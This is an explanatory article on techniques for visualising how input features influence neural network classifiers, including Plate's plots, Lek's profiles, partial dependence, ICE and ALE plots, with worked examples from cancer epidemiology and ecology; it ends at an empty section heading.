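# Showing how input features influence a neural network's classifications: the methods of Plate and colleagues, of Olden, and their successors

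## What it means for a feature to influence a classifier

A classifier is a model that gives each case a class, or a probability for each class. For example, it might classify patients as having lung cancer or not, using input features such as age, years of smoking and glasses of beer a week. Older papers call features variables or predictors. A neural network classifier passes the features through one or more layers of small calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs fit a set of cases with known classes. Networks often predict well, but nobody can tell by reading these numbers whether smoking mattered more than beer.

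Two well-known methods for showing how features influence a neural network's output date from around 2000. Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, plotted the output of a lung cancer risk model against each of its features. In ecology, Julian Olden and his co-workers calculated each feature's influence from the network's weights. Both approaches have successors. Two methods can rank the same model's features differently without either being wrong, because "influence" can mean several things.

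### One coefficient for one feature

Logistic regression is the simpler model that epidemiologists mostly used before networks, and a network consists of pieces that look very much like it.

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.95 to log-odds of about 3, and a probability of 0.05 to about −3. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up as many contributions as it likes on this scale and still end with a legitimate probability. The logistic function S makes the conversion back:

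S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With two features, x1 and x2, logistic regression is then

z = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2, and p = S(z).

One extra unit of x1 adds b1 to the log-odds for every patient, whatever their starting value of x1 and their value of x2. This multiplies the odds by e^b1, which makes the effect easy to put into words. Plate, Band and colleagues give an example in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*: smoking 20 to 29 cigarettes a day multiplies a man's odds of developing lung cancer by 11.5 compared with not smoking, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.44.

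Even in this model, the effect is constant only on the log-odds scale. A factor of 11.5 on the odds turns a probability of 1% into about 10% and a probability of 50% into 92%, so how much smoking raises the probability depends on the starting probability. The coefficient also depends on the unit of measurement. If an analyst records smoking in months instead of years, its coefficient shrinks to a twelfth while every prediction stays the same, so comparing coefficients requires a common scale. These problems are manageable, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) counts linear models among the few kinds that researchers generally accept as interpretable, along with decision trees and rules.

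### What a hidden layer changes

A feedforward network sends signals in one direction only, from the features to the output. In the simplest useful version there is a single layer of hidden units between the two. Each hidden unit multiplies every feature by a connection weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a curved function to the sum. If that function is the logistic function, hidden unit j computes

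h_j = S(a_j + w_1j·x1 + w_2j·x2),

which has exactly the form of a logistic regression. The output unit then treats the hidden values as its own inputs:

z = c + v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + …, and p = S(z).

The textbook chapter *Neural networks and deep learning* gives nearly the same formula, with a linear output, and recommends examining each hidden unit as a small regression model. This is good advice for a network with two hidden units, but it is harder to follow with 128, the number in the chapter's larger example.

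The log-odds are still a plain sum, but a sum of hidden values, and the features reach it only through the curve. A little calculus gives the cost. The change in log-odds per unit of feature i, for a very small change, is

slope for feature i = Σ_j v_j · w_ij · h_j·(1 − h_j).

In logistic regression the corresponding slope is the feature's coefficient. In the network, each term of the slope includes the factor h_j·(1 − h_j), which is 0.25 when the hidden unit's output is 0.5 and close to zero when that output is near 0 or 1. The slope therefore depends on the feature's current value and on the other features, which also help determine h_j. Statisticians call this dependence on other features an interaction. Because the terms can differ in sign, a feature can raise the network's output for some inputs and lower it for others.

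People use neural networks because they can fit curves and interactions. But a network that does so has no equivalent of the single number per feature that makes logistic regression easy to report.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two hidden units and two features, which stand for nothing in particular. It is small enough that a reader can check any method against it with a pocket calculator.

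h1 = S(2·x1 + x2 + 3)

h2 = S(2·x1 − x2 − 3)

z = 6·h1 − 6·h2 − 3

p = S(z)

To get a prediction, one works through the lines from top to bottom, which is a forward pass. For a case with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | S(0 + 0 + 3) | 0.953 |
| Second hidden unit | S(0 − 0 − 3) | 0.047 |
| Log-odds | 6 × 0.953 − 6 × 0.047 − 3 | 2.43 |
| Probability | S(2.43) | 0.92 |

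The first hidden unit is almost fully on, the second is almost off, and the network gives this case a 92% probability of belonging to the class.

With x2 kept at 0, the slope of the log-odds with respect to x1 is about +2.28 at x1 = −1, so a small increase in x1 raises the log-odds there. The slope is exactly zero at x1 = 0, because the effects of the two hidden units cancel, and about −2.28 at x1 = 1. Any single coefficient for x1 would have to summarize all three slopes. Their average is zero, which would suggest that the network ignores x1.

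The inputs also interact. When x2 is −3, both hidden units receive the same sum, 2·x1, and their contributions cancel. The log-odds then stay at −3, and p stays at about 0.05, whatever the value of x1. How much x1 matters therefore depends on the value of x2.

### Querying the model or reading its weights

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes an interpreter in this setting as able to query the model but unable to access its internal structure. With the example network, such an interpreter could enter (0, 0) and get 0.92, then enter (2, 0) and get 0.20, without learning any of the weights. The same procedure works on a decision tree or on the average of fifty networks. A weight-based method needs access to the connection weights and a network with the layout it assumes.

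Different sets of weights, however, can compute the same function. Since S(−u) = 1 − S(u), replacing the second hidden unit of the example with S(−2·x1 + x2 + 3) and changing the last step to z = 6·h1 + 6·h2 − 9 reverses the sign of several weights but leaves every prediction unchanged. No black-box method could distinguish the two versions. A weight-based measure that did distinguish them would be measuring something other than what the network does to its inputs.

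That case is harmless, since it only relabels a hidden unit. *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, describes a more troublesome case that arises in practice, where networks with the same layout and training data can end up with different weights and yet make very similar predictions. *Neural networks and deep learning* reports that even the small network in its penguin example varies surprisingly from one fit to the next unless the analyst fixes the random starting point. A finding about influence in one trained network should therefore be treated as specific to that network until it has been checked in others trained on the same data.

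### The whole dataset or one case

A cancer researcher may want to know how drinking relates to risk across thousands of people, while a patient wants to know why the model put her own risk at 30%. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar distinction between global and local interpretability, but their standard for "global" requires much more than a ranking of features. A person must be able to follow the model's whole logic, to every possible outcome, and few of the methods for networks come close to making that possible.

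The two kinds of influence can differ completely. In the example network, a small change to x1 has no effect on the output for the case at (0, 0) but a considerable effect for a case at (1, 0). A method that summarises a dataset has to combine such cases, so its result depends on which cases the dataset contains. If every x1 in the data were very close to zero, x1 would hardly affect the output for any case.

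For a single case, the importance of x1 depends on the alternative value it is compared with. At (0, 0), the slope for x1 is zero, so a slight change in x1 barely affects the probability, but moving x1 from 0 to 2 lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.20.

### The model or the world

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, credit earlier work by Jiang and Owen with separating three notions of a variable's importance. The first, which is the one discussed so far, is how much changing the variable changes the fitted function's output. The second is the variable's contribution to predictive accuracy, which an analyst can estimate by shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much worse the predictions get. These two can differ, because a badly overfitted network may react strongly to a feature that is pure noise. The third is the variable's causal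 effect, which is how much the outcome would change if someone intervened to change that feature in reality while holding the others fixed.

Only the causal notion concerns how nature works, and a model can do very well on the other two without capturing causes. Zhao and Hastie give a simple example in which hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can fit a regression in the other direction, estimating from the grades how long each student studied. The grade rightly has a large coefficient in that model, but giving students a few extra points would not change how long they had studied.

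*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models, a system of readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was correct about past patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care brought their death rate below that of other patients. But sending asthmatics home because of the rule could have killed some of them.

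Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The researchers set the networks aside anyway. They inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern, since the rule system had. Nobody had observed the networks making that mistake, although some accounts say otherwise. The researchers could have repaired that fault, but they worried about others they had no means of seeing. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but in that model an analyst could find the negative coefficient for asthma and change it.

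A good influence method could have shown the project that asthma lowered the network's predicted risk, but not why, because the reason lay in hospital admission practice. It took someone who knew about hospitals to recognise the result as dangerous. *Opening the black box of neural networks* likewise cautions its clinical readers that these methods describe an association between a feature and the outcome, after adjustment for the other features in the model, and that this association may not be causal.

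### Why epidemiologists and ecologists wanted this

Epidemiologists in the 1990s had interpretable models such as logistic regression, but logistic regression finds only the relationships that the analyst thought to include. The analyst must add a threshold in the effect of drinking, or an interaction between drinking and smoking, to the equation beforehand. Plate and colleagues considered this impractical unless there are only a few variables or the analyst already has particular effects in mind. Their cancer models used up to 27 predictors, which makes 351 possible pairs. A neural network can find such relationships without the analyst specifying them, and Plate and colleagues saw it partly as a check that a simple model was not missing something important.

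Comparing a neural network with a regression is of limited use if it yields only a better score. An epidemiologist who learns that the network predicts better will want to know which habit, at what dose and in combination with what, accounts for the difference. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998), in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, speculated that networks would be useful for pattern recognition and complicated classification but would do badly on problems that involve distinct effects of distinguishable predictors, such as this one.

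Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, report that neural networks were also called a "black box" in ecology. Their use as a statistical technique was growing there, but people believed that they gave little insight into what each variable contributed. Learning what each variable contributes is a main reason for a field ecologist to build a model, and a model can predict where a fish species lives without showing whether temperature or depth has anything to do with it.

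## Plotting the output against one feature at a time

Before Tony Plate and his co-workers published their method of drawing a network, they tested whether neural networks could be useful in cancer research. Their 1996 study compared networks with standard statistical models on data from British Columbia. The best predictions came from averaging the outputs of eighteen networks, known as a committee. A committee has no single set of weights to interpret, but an analyst can still plot its output against each input in turn.

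### The 1996 cancer study

The BC Cancer Agency had questionnaires from 15,463 people diagnosed with cancer between 1983 and 1989, with details of their lifetime tobacco and alcohol use. Plate and colleagues dropped 5,901 records because some of those details were missing and there was no simple way to handle the gaps in a neural network. They randomly set aside 3,195 of the 9,562 complete records for testing and fitted their models to the other 6,367.

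The networks' 19 input features were age at diagnosis and, for each of six habits (cigarettes, cigars, pipes, beer, wine and spirits), years of consumption, amount per day or week, and years since quitting. The fullest logistic regressions also included the square of age and yes/no variables such as "ever smoked". The networks were not given these, because a flexible model should learn such transformations by itself.

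Everyone in the data had cancer. For squamous cell lung cancer, Plate and colleagues compared 694 patients who had it with 3,694 patients whose cancers had no suspected link with tobacco, such as colon cancer and melanoma. Cancer epidemiologists commonly do this because an unbiased sample of people without cancer is hard to collect. But the resulting probability applies to this particular mix of patients and is not a person's chance of getting lung cancer, so the shape of a plotted curve means more than its height.

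The study repeated this for 28 cancer sites (places in the body), each with its own models. Logistic regression fits a straight line for each feature on the log-odds scale. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each straight line with a smooth curve:

z = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each curve depends on a single feature, so a GAM of this kind can fit curved relationships but not interactions. Classification trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions, can fit both, and so can neural networks.

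Plate and colleagues scored every model by its deviance on the test records, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit what happened. If the model gives a patient probability p of having the cancer and she has it, she adds −2·ln(p) to the total; if she does not, she adds −2·ln(1 − p). With p = 0.92, she adds 0.17 if she has the cancer and 5.05 if she does not, so confident mistakes raise the deviance sharply. They compared each model with a null model that gives every patient the same probability, the frequency of the cancer in the training data. A 0% reduction in deviance means that a model does no better than the null model, and 100% would mean perfect prediction.

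For squamous cell lung cancer, the best models reduced the null deviance by just over 25%. In a group with 694 cases and 3,694 controls, this would lower the average deviance per patient from about 0.87 to about 0.65. Most other sites were much harder to predict. Across all 28 sites combined, the committee of networks reduced the deviance by 8.3%, while a logistic regression that used only age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1%. The other five habits, along with any thresholds and interactions the networks found, therefore added little more than one percentage point to the reduction.

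The committee's advantage was small, but Plate and colleagues found it consistent. On 21 of the 28 sites, the committee did better than a stepwise logistic regression that could choose from all the variables. They calculated that two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.25% of the time. This calculation treats the sites as independent, which slightly overstates the evidence because the models for different sites shared many of their controls.

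Ordinary networks with two hidden units and no real control on overfitting predicted worse than the null model. Choosing the number of hidden units by cross-validation helped, but the networks still predicted less well than the regression on age and smoking. For the committee, Plate and colleagues used David MacKay's Bayesian method, which penalises large weights and estimates the size of the penalty from the data. They trained 36 networks for each site, with one to four hidden units, and kept the 18 that ranked best by this method. The failures of the ordinary networks matter for plotting, because a plot can accurately show an overfitted function that predicts worse than the null model.

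### Planted thresholds and interactions

The small advantage had two possible explanations. The effects of tobacco and alcohol on cancer risk may be nearly additive on the log-odds scale, or the data may have contained thresholds and interactions that the strong control on overfitting stopped the networks from fitting.

To find out, Plate and colleagues invented six artificial cancer sites for the same subjects. Each had a background trend half as strong as the one in a good logistic model of lung cancer, plus one complication:

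| Planted effect | Definition | Subjects affected, of 9,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent threshold | More than 1 beer a week | 4,334 |
| Rare threshold | More than 10 beers a week | 1,550 |
| Interaction | Years of beer drinking times years of cigar smoking | 482 |

Every effect came in a weak and a strong version. The risk formula gave each subject a probability, and a random draw then decided whether that subject was a case. Because Plate and colleagues knew the formula, they could fit a logistic regression with exactly the right terms and use it as a benchmark for the other models.

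The committee of networks and averaged sets of trees both predicted about as well as this correctly specified regression. Regressions that lacked the right terms did much worse. The overfitting controls evidently had not stopped the networks from fitting complications of this size, which makes it more likely that the real data contained few of them. The real data could still contain subtler effects, since two of the three planted effects were jumps in a single variable and the third, an interaction, was a plain product.

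This experiment tested only prediction. A network that matches the correct regression must have fitted something like the beer threshold, but its deviance score does not show that the threshold concerns beer or that it lies at ten a week. Plate and colleagues already knew this for the artificial sites because they had built the effects into the data. With real data, an analyst needs a way to see the function the network has fitted.

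### From additive curves to networks

Researchers had drawn pictures of networks before. In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) recommended displaying the parameters, the numbers that encode what a network has learned. Duh and colleagues mapped regions of uniform risk in the plane of their original covariates and used the maps to judge how many hidden units a network needed. Three were too few to separate cases from controls fully, and five seemed about right, with some risk of overfitting. Such a map shows the entire function when a network has two features, but the cancer networks had nineteen.

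A GAM avoids the problem of dimensions because its log-odds are a constant plus a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. An analyst can plot f1 against x1, f2 against x2, and so on, and these graphs together with the constant are the complete model. The shape of each curve doesn't depend on the other features. Plate (1999), in *Accuracy Versus Interpretability in Flexible Modeling*, describes a technique that adapts these plots to models that are not additive, and says that it shows the overall effect of each input, which inputs interact, and how strong the interactions are.

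Plate and colleagues had presented a method for neural networks in four pages at a 1997 conference in Dunedin, New Zealand, and published the journal version in 2000. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, summarise it as a scatterplot of the network's predictions for each variable, made by sampling points from the space of possible inputs. In its barest form, a plot of this kind takes three steps:

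1. Sample a number of points, each of which is a complete list of feature values.
2. Run every point through the model and record the output.
3. For each feature, draw a graph with that feature's value on the horizontal axis and the output on the vertical axis, and mark every sampled point on it.

All the graphs use the same set of predictions. A plain scatterplot doesn't hold the other features constant, so two points with the same value of x1 can have different heights.

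Suppose we plot the log-odds of the example network from the previous section against x1, using the nine points that combine x1 = −5, 0 and 5 with x2 = −3, 0 and 3. At x1 = −5, the three log-odds are almost equal, at −3.00, −2.99 and −2.89. At x1 = 0 they are −3.00, 2.43 and 2.97, and at x1 = 5 they are the same as at −5. The points rise in the middle, so they don't follow a straight line. They also spread out there, which shows that the network isn't additive, because in an additive model a change in x1 would move all three points by the same amount.

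Unequal spread is a sign of interaction if the analyst samples the features independently, but equal spread does not rule out interaction. Suppose that, as the feature increases, the output rises from −1 to 1 for half of the sampled cases and falls from 1 to −1 for the other half. Both ends of the graph then have half their points at −1 and half at 1. The analyst can see the interaction only by joining the points that belong to the same case. Goldstein and colleagues later did this with individual conditional expectation plots, and they considered the method of Plate and colleagues the closest forerunner of their own.

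Plate and colleagues, who demonstrated their visualisation on the lung cancer model, recommend it for reasonably smooth models with continuous inputs and a small number of outputs. A yes/no feature has only two values, so there is no curve to look at. Each output needs its own set of graphs, so a model covering 28 cancer sites with 19 features each would need 532 graphs. Smoothness matters because the graphs would miss a narrow spike between two sampled points.

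It is a black-box method, and Plate and colleagues point out that it works for any predictive statistical model, including committees. Goldstein and colleagues object that it was applied only to neural networks and had no readily available implementation. The first objection seems too narrow, since Plate used the same technique, or a similar one, on Gaussian process models, which are flexible models closely related to feedforward networks. The lack of software may have mattered more in practice.

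### Effect curves of the example network

An effect curve is the model's output plotted against one feature while the other features stay at stated values. To draw one for x1 in the example network, an analyst fixes x2, enters a series of values for x1, and records p each time. Three settings of x2 give the following probabilities:

| x1 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
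| x2 = −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x2 = 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| x2 = 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With x2 = 0, the curve is a hump. As x1 rises from −5, the hidden unit h1 switches on at around x1 = −1.5 and adds as much as 6 to the log-odds. At around x1 = 1.5, the hidden unit h2 switches on and cancels this increase. Raising x2 to 3 moves the switching points apart, to −3 and 3, so the hump becomes a wide plateau. Lowering x2 to −3 brings them together at zero, which produces the flat curve.

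A researcher who saw only the flat curve would conclude that x1 has no influence, while one who saw only the hump would conclude that it has a great deal. Each would be right, but only for the value of x2 they had chosen. An effect curve is therefore incomplete without the values at which the other features were held.

In this network, increasing x2 never lowers the output, whereas increasing x1 can raise or lower it. With x1 = 0, raising x2 from −3 to 3 takes the probability from 0.05 to 0.95. With x1 = 5, the same change leaves the probability at 0.05 to two decimals.

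### Why the difference is an interaction

If x1 and x2 did not interact, the log-odds would be a sum, g(x1) + h(x2), with one function for each feature. Changing x2 from −3 to 0 would then add h(0) − h(−3) to the log-odds. This amount does not depend on x1, so it would be the same everywhere along the curve. Goldstein and colleagues use the same argument to show that, without interactions, all the curves for a feature have the same shape and differ only in level.

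In the example network, the gap between the curves for x2 = −3 and x2 = 0 is about 0.005 on the log-odds scale when x1 = −5, and 5.43 when x1 = 0. No choice of g and h can produce both gaps, so the features interact.

This test depends on the scale. A logistic regression with no interaction on the log-odds scale still has effect curves of different shapes on the probability scale, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts from different starting points.

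Plotting probabilities can also hide an interaction. If x2 is −6 in the example network, the hump turns upside down: as x1 goes from −5 to 0, the log-odds fall from about −3 to −8.4, a change as large as the rise at x2 = 0. On the probability scale, this is a drop from 0.05 to 0.0002, which looks almost flat on a graph running from 0 to 1. Log-odds are better for finding interactions, but a patient or doctor who wants to know the predicted risk will need probabilities, so it is worth drawing both.

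### Lek's profile method

Ecologists had a similar technique from the mid-1990s. Sovan Lek and colleagues described it briefly in 1996, and Muriel Gevrey, Ioannis Dimopoulos and Lek gave a fuller account in 2003. According to the R tutorial *Sensitivity analysis for a neural network*, the analyst moves one feature from its minimum to its maximum while holding all the others at a fixed quantile of their values. (The 20th percentile, for example, is the value that a fifth of the cases fall below.) The analyst repeats this at other quantiles and draws one curve for each. R-bloggers' *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* shows six curves, with the other features at their minimum, their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and their maximum.

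Suppose the values of x2 in a dataset are spread evenly between −3 and 3. The six settings are −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3, and the profile for x1 consists of six curves. At x1 = 0 their heights are 0.05, 0.56, 0.88, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95. The curves show a hump that disappears at the lowest setting of x2. Raising x2 above the middle of its range mainly makes the hump wider. For a network with two features, this is close to a complete description.

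The profile method has a weakness when there are more than two features, because it moves all the other features through their quantiles together. Suppose the example network had a third feature, x3, with the same distribution as x2, and used x2 − x3 wherever it now uses x2. At each of the six settings x2 would equal x3, so the difference would be zero and all six curves would show the same hump. The analyst would see no interaction, even though x1 would make no difference for a case with x2 = 0 and x3 = 3. No profile would include a case with one feature low and another high. A scatterplot of sampled points would include such cases if the sample contained any.

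The tutorial's author, who wrote an R function for the profile method, notes that it also works for other statistical models and demonstrates it on a linear regression. He writes that more conventional analyses lead to similar conclusions in most cases, and he would reserve neural networks for very large samples where other methods have proved inconclusive. The cancer study supports this view, since its eighteen networks differed by 1.2 points from a regression on age and smoking.

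### Many features at once

In *Learning from methylomes*, Champigny, Unda and colleagues (2019) used a neural network with two hidden layers to classify tissue samples from balsam poplars as leaf or wood. The inputs were the levels of methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at 14 places in the genome. The network classified all 33 test samples correctly. To see how it told the tissues apart, they generated 137,214 combinations of input values, computed the network's prediction for each, and plotted the probability of each tissue against the methylation level at each place.

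The plots were strongly curved. At all 14 places, the probability of leaf peaked at a lower level of methylation than the probability of wood. But at two of these places, the leaf samples were on average more methylated than the wood samples, so comparing averages would have led to the opposite conclusion. Champigny and colleagues suggest that the network had used a pattern present in only a minority of the samples there. Neither the network's perfect test score nor the raw averages would have revealed this.

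*Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization* (2023) describes another option, trellis plots, which show the output as a function of two chosen features in a series of panels, one for each combination of values of the remaining features. The plots neither average over the remaining features nor vary them together. An interaction can still go unseen if it appears only at values of the remaining features that have no panel. Adding panels soon becomes impractical. The cancer networks have 19 features, so plotting a single pair with only three values for each of the other 17 would require 129,140,163 panels.

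In his 1999 paper, Plate dealt with interactions by constraining the model rather than trying to plot them all. He fitted a series of Gaussian process models, starting with a completely flexible one and making each later one more nearly additive. At each stage an analyst can check how much of the fitted function is still non-additive and how much the test error has grown. If the error hardly changes, the interactions contributed little to accuracy, and the analyst can use the additive model, which one curve per feature describes fully. If the error rises sharply, the phenomenon is probably not additive, and no set of separate curves will describe it accurately.

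## Average curves, individual curves and unrealistic inputs

A model with interactions has a different effect curve for every setting of the other features, so an analyst who wants one graph per feature has to combine the curves. In 2001 the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed averaging them. The resulting graph, called a partial dependence plot, is still widely used and works for any model whose predictions one can compute.

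Write f for the model's output, x1 for the feature of interest and "rest" for all the other features. The partial dependence of f on x1, at the value v, is

PD(v) = E[f(v, rest)],

where E is the average over the distribution that the other features have in the population. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the analyst averages over the n cases in a dataset:

PD(v) ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i f(v, rest_i).

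In practice, one sets x1 to v in every row of the dataset, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the rows through the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a series of values of v gives the curve.

Suppose a dataset for the example network has three cases, with x2 at −3, 0 and 3. Their effect curves for x1 are the three rows of probabilities in the previous section. The average curve is 0.05 at x1 = −5, rises to 0.64 at x1 = 0 and falls back to 0.05 at x1 = 5. But none of the cases has a probability near 0.64 at x1 = 0, where one stays at 0.05 and the other two are above 0.9.

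### An effect that averages to nothing

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation in which the average is much more misleading. They generated 1,000 cases from

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X3 ≥ 0) equals 1 if X3 is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. All three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for X2 is therefore −5 when X3 is negative and −5 + 10 = +5 when it is not. Each happens half the time, so the average slope is zero.

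They fitted boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to these data, and the partial dependence plot for X2 came out almost flat, even though a scatterplot of the raw data clearly showed that X2 mattered. The calculation was correct, since the average effect really is about zero. Friedman himself had recommended the plot for cases where the effect of the chosen feature does not depend too strongly on the others.

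The remedy of Goldstein and colleagues is to leave out the averaging. An individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot, has one curve for each case i:

ICE_i(v) = f(v, rest_i).

The partial dependence curve is the mean of the individual ICE curves, so an analyst can draw it over them without running the network again. In the simulation, the ICE plot for X2 shows one group of rising lines and one of falling lines.

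The same thing can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a tree-based model to 156 patients from a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between the treatments, but for individual patients, switching treatment changed the predicted depression score by −3 to +3 points, almost a fifth of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine. Each patient's curve has only two points, and one of them is a prediction for a treatment that the patient did not receive.

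### Centred curves, slopes and what parallel lines prove

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. The centred version subtracts from each curve its own value at a common starting point x*, usually the lowest or highest value in the data:

centred ICE_i(v) = f(v, rest_i) − f(x*, rest_i).

On the log-odds scale with x* = −5, the curves for the three cases of the example network all start at 0. At x1 = 0, their values are 0, 5.43 and 5.86.

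The derivative version plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. If x1 doesn't interact with other features, all the slopes at a given value are equal and the plot shows a single line. The standard deviation of the slopes shows at which values of the feature the interactions occur. In the simulation, the slopes for X3 differ only between about −0.025 and 0.025, where X3 crosses zero and the effect of X2 reverses. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* calls the derivative plot slow and rather impractical. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because the slope formula in the first section gives every derivative directly.

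If the centred curves all coincide, the original curves are parallel. Call the shared curve g(v). Then, for every case,

f(v, rest_i) = g(v) + f(x*, rest_i),

which is a function of x1 plus a function of the other features. The fitted model is additive in x1, and the partial dependence curve tells the analyst everything about how x1 affects the output. This holds only on the scale of the plot, and only for the values of x1 and the settings of the other features that the analyst has tried. A partial dependence plot by itself can never establish it, because crossing curves and parallel curves can have the same average.

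Parallel curves show that the model has no interaction between the plotted feature and the others, but the features may still interact in reality. An overfitted model can also produce crossing curves when there is no real interaction. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for whether an apparent interaction is real. They fit an additive model to the data, generate 19 artificial datasets from it, and refit the original kind of model to each. They then mix the real ICE plot in with the 19 artificial ones. If a viewer can pick it out, the interaction is significant at the 5% level.

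The real plot was easy to find for the depression trial but much harder to find for a neural network with three hidden units that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. In that network, a higher pH raised the predicted score of strong wines, but for many weak wines it first lowered the score and then raised it. Goldstein and colleagues considered the evidence for a real interaction only modest, and the final rise for weak wines was in a region with no such wines.

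Each ICE curve joins predictions for one real case, whereas Plate and colleagues plotted sampled points. Goldstein and colleagues suggest drawing ICE curves from random points to explore regions without data, an idea they credit to Plate and colleagues but did not try. Exploring such regions on purpose is reasonable, but partial dependence and ICE plots include predictions for them anyway, and the analyst may not notice.

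### Inputs that no case has

*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for the insurance industry, gives a simple example of unrealistic inputs. To compute the partial dependence on height at 1.80 metres, an analyst sets everyone's height to that value, even for people who weigh 10 kg. In a lung cancer model, the same procedure could give fifty years of smoking to a patient aged 45.

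A model gives an output for unrealistic inputs, but no training case constrained that output. Its prediction depends on the type of model and, for a neural network, partly on the random starting weights. Averaging mixes these arbitrary values with the meaningful ones.

ICE plots have the same fault but can make it visible. Goldstein and colleagues simulated cases in which x1 and x2 were never both positive, fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and marked each case's real value of x1 with a dot on its curve. The curves for cases with positive x2 had no dots where x1 was positive, but the predictions kept rising there because the forest had carried over a pattern from elsewhere in the data.

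A marginal plot averages only over cases whose own x1 is close to v, so it uses only realistic inputs. However, the resulting curve also includes the effects of other features that vary with x1. If f = x1 + x2², the marginal plot for x1 shows x1 plus the average of x2² among cases with that x1. Similarly, a curve for height would include much of the effect of weight.

### Accumulated local effects

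Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a way round both problems; Jingyu Zhu is co-author of the journal version of 2020. Their method, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

ALE(v) = ∫ from z0 to v of E[∂f/∂x1 (z, rest) | x1 = z] dz − constant.

The expression inside the integral is the average slope of f with respect to x1 over only those cases whose x1 is close to z. The integral adds up these slopes from z0, just below the smallest value in the data. The constant shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

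To estimate the curve, the analyst divides the range of x1 into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases. For each case in an interval, the analyst runs the model with x1 at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, then subtracts the second output from the first. The average difference is the interval's step, and the curve is the running total of the steps. Each case's x1 changes only slightly from its real value. In the example f = x1 + x2², both runs contain the same x2², so it cancels and the step is the width of the interval.

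We can show the calculation on the example network with three cases whose features are perfectly correlated, (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and three intervals for x1. Real data would have many more cases per interval, and the steps would be averages.

| Interval of x1 | x2 of the case in it | Log-odds at lower edge | Log-odds at upper edge | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | −2 | −2.965 | −1.671 | +1.294 | 1.294 |
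| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1.346 | 1.346 | 0 | 1.294 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2.710 | −1.386 | −4.096 | −2.802 |

Before centring, the ALE curve rises by 1.29, stays level and then falls by 4.10. The partial dependence curve for the same three cases is symmetrical, rising from −2.36 to 0.80, staying level and falling back to −2.36. The curves differ because x1 has little effect when x2 is low. The ALE curve reflects this because cases with a low x1 also have a low x2. Partial dependence includes inputs such as x1 = −3 with x2 = 2, which are unlike any of the cases.

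The marginal plot would rise from −2.76 at x1 = −2 to 2.43 at x1 = 0, a difference of 5.19. If one raises x1 first and then x2, raising x2 contributes 2.66 of this difference, so about half the apparent effect of x1 comes from x2.

Apley tested ALE on neural networks fitted to data from a known function. He generated 200 cases close to the line x2 = x1, with the outcome equal to x1 + x2² plus a little noise, and fitted a network with ten hidden units. He repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were always close to the true straight line for x1 and parabola for x2, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much use. Evidently, networks can agree where there are data and still differ widely elsewhere.

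ALE is also faster because it needs only two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. With census data on 30,162 people and a boosted-tree model, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical in that example, so correlated features do not always make partial dependence misleading.

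### Objections to accumulated local effects

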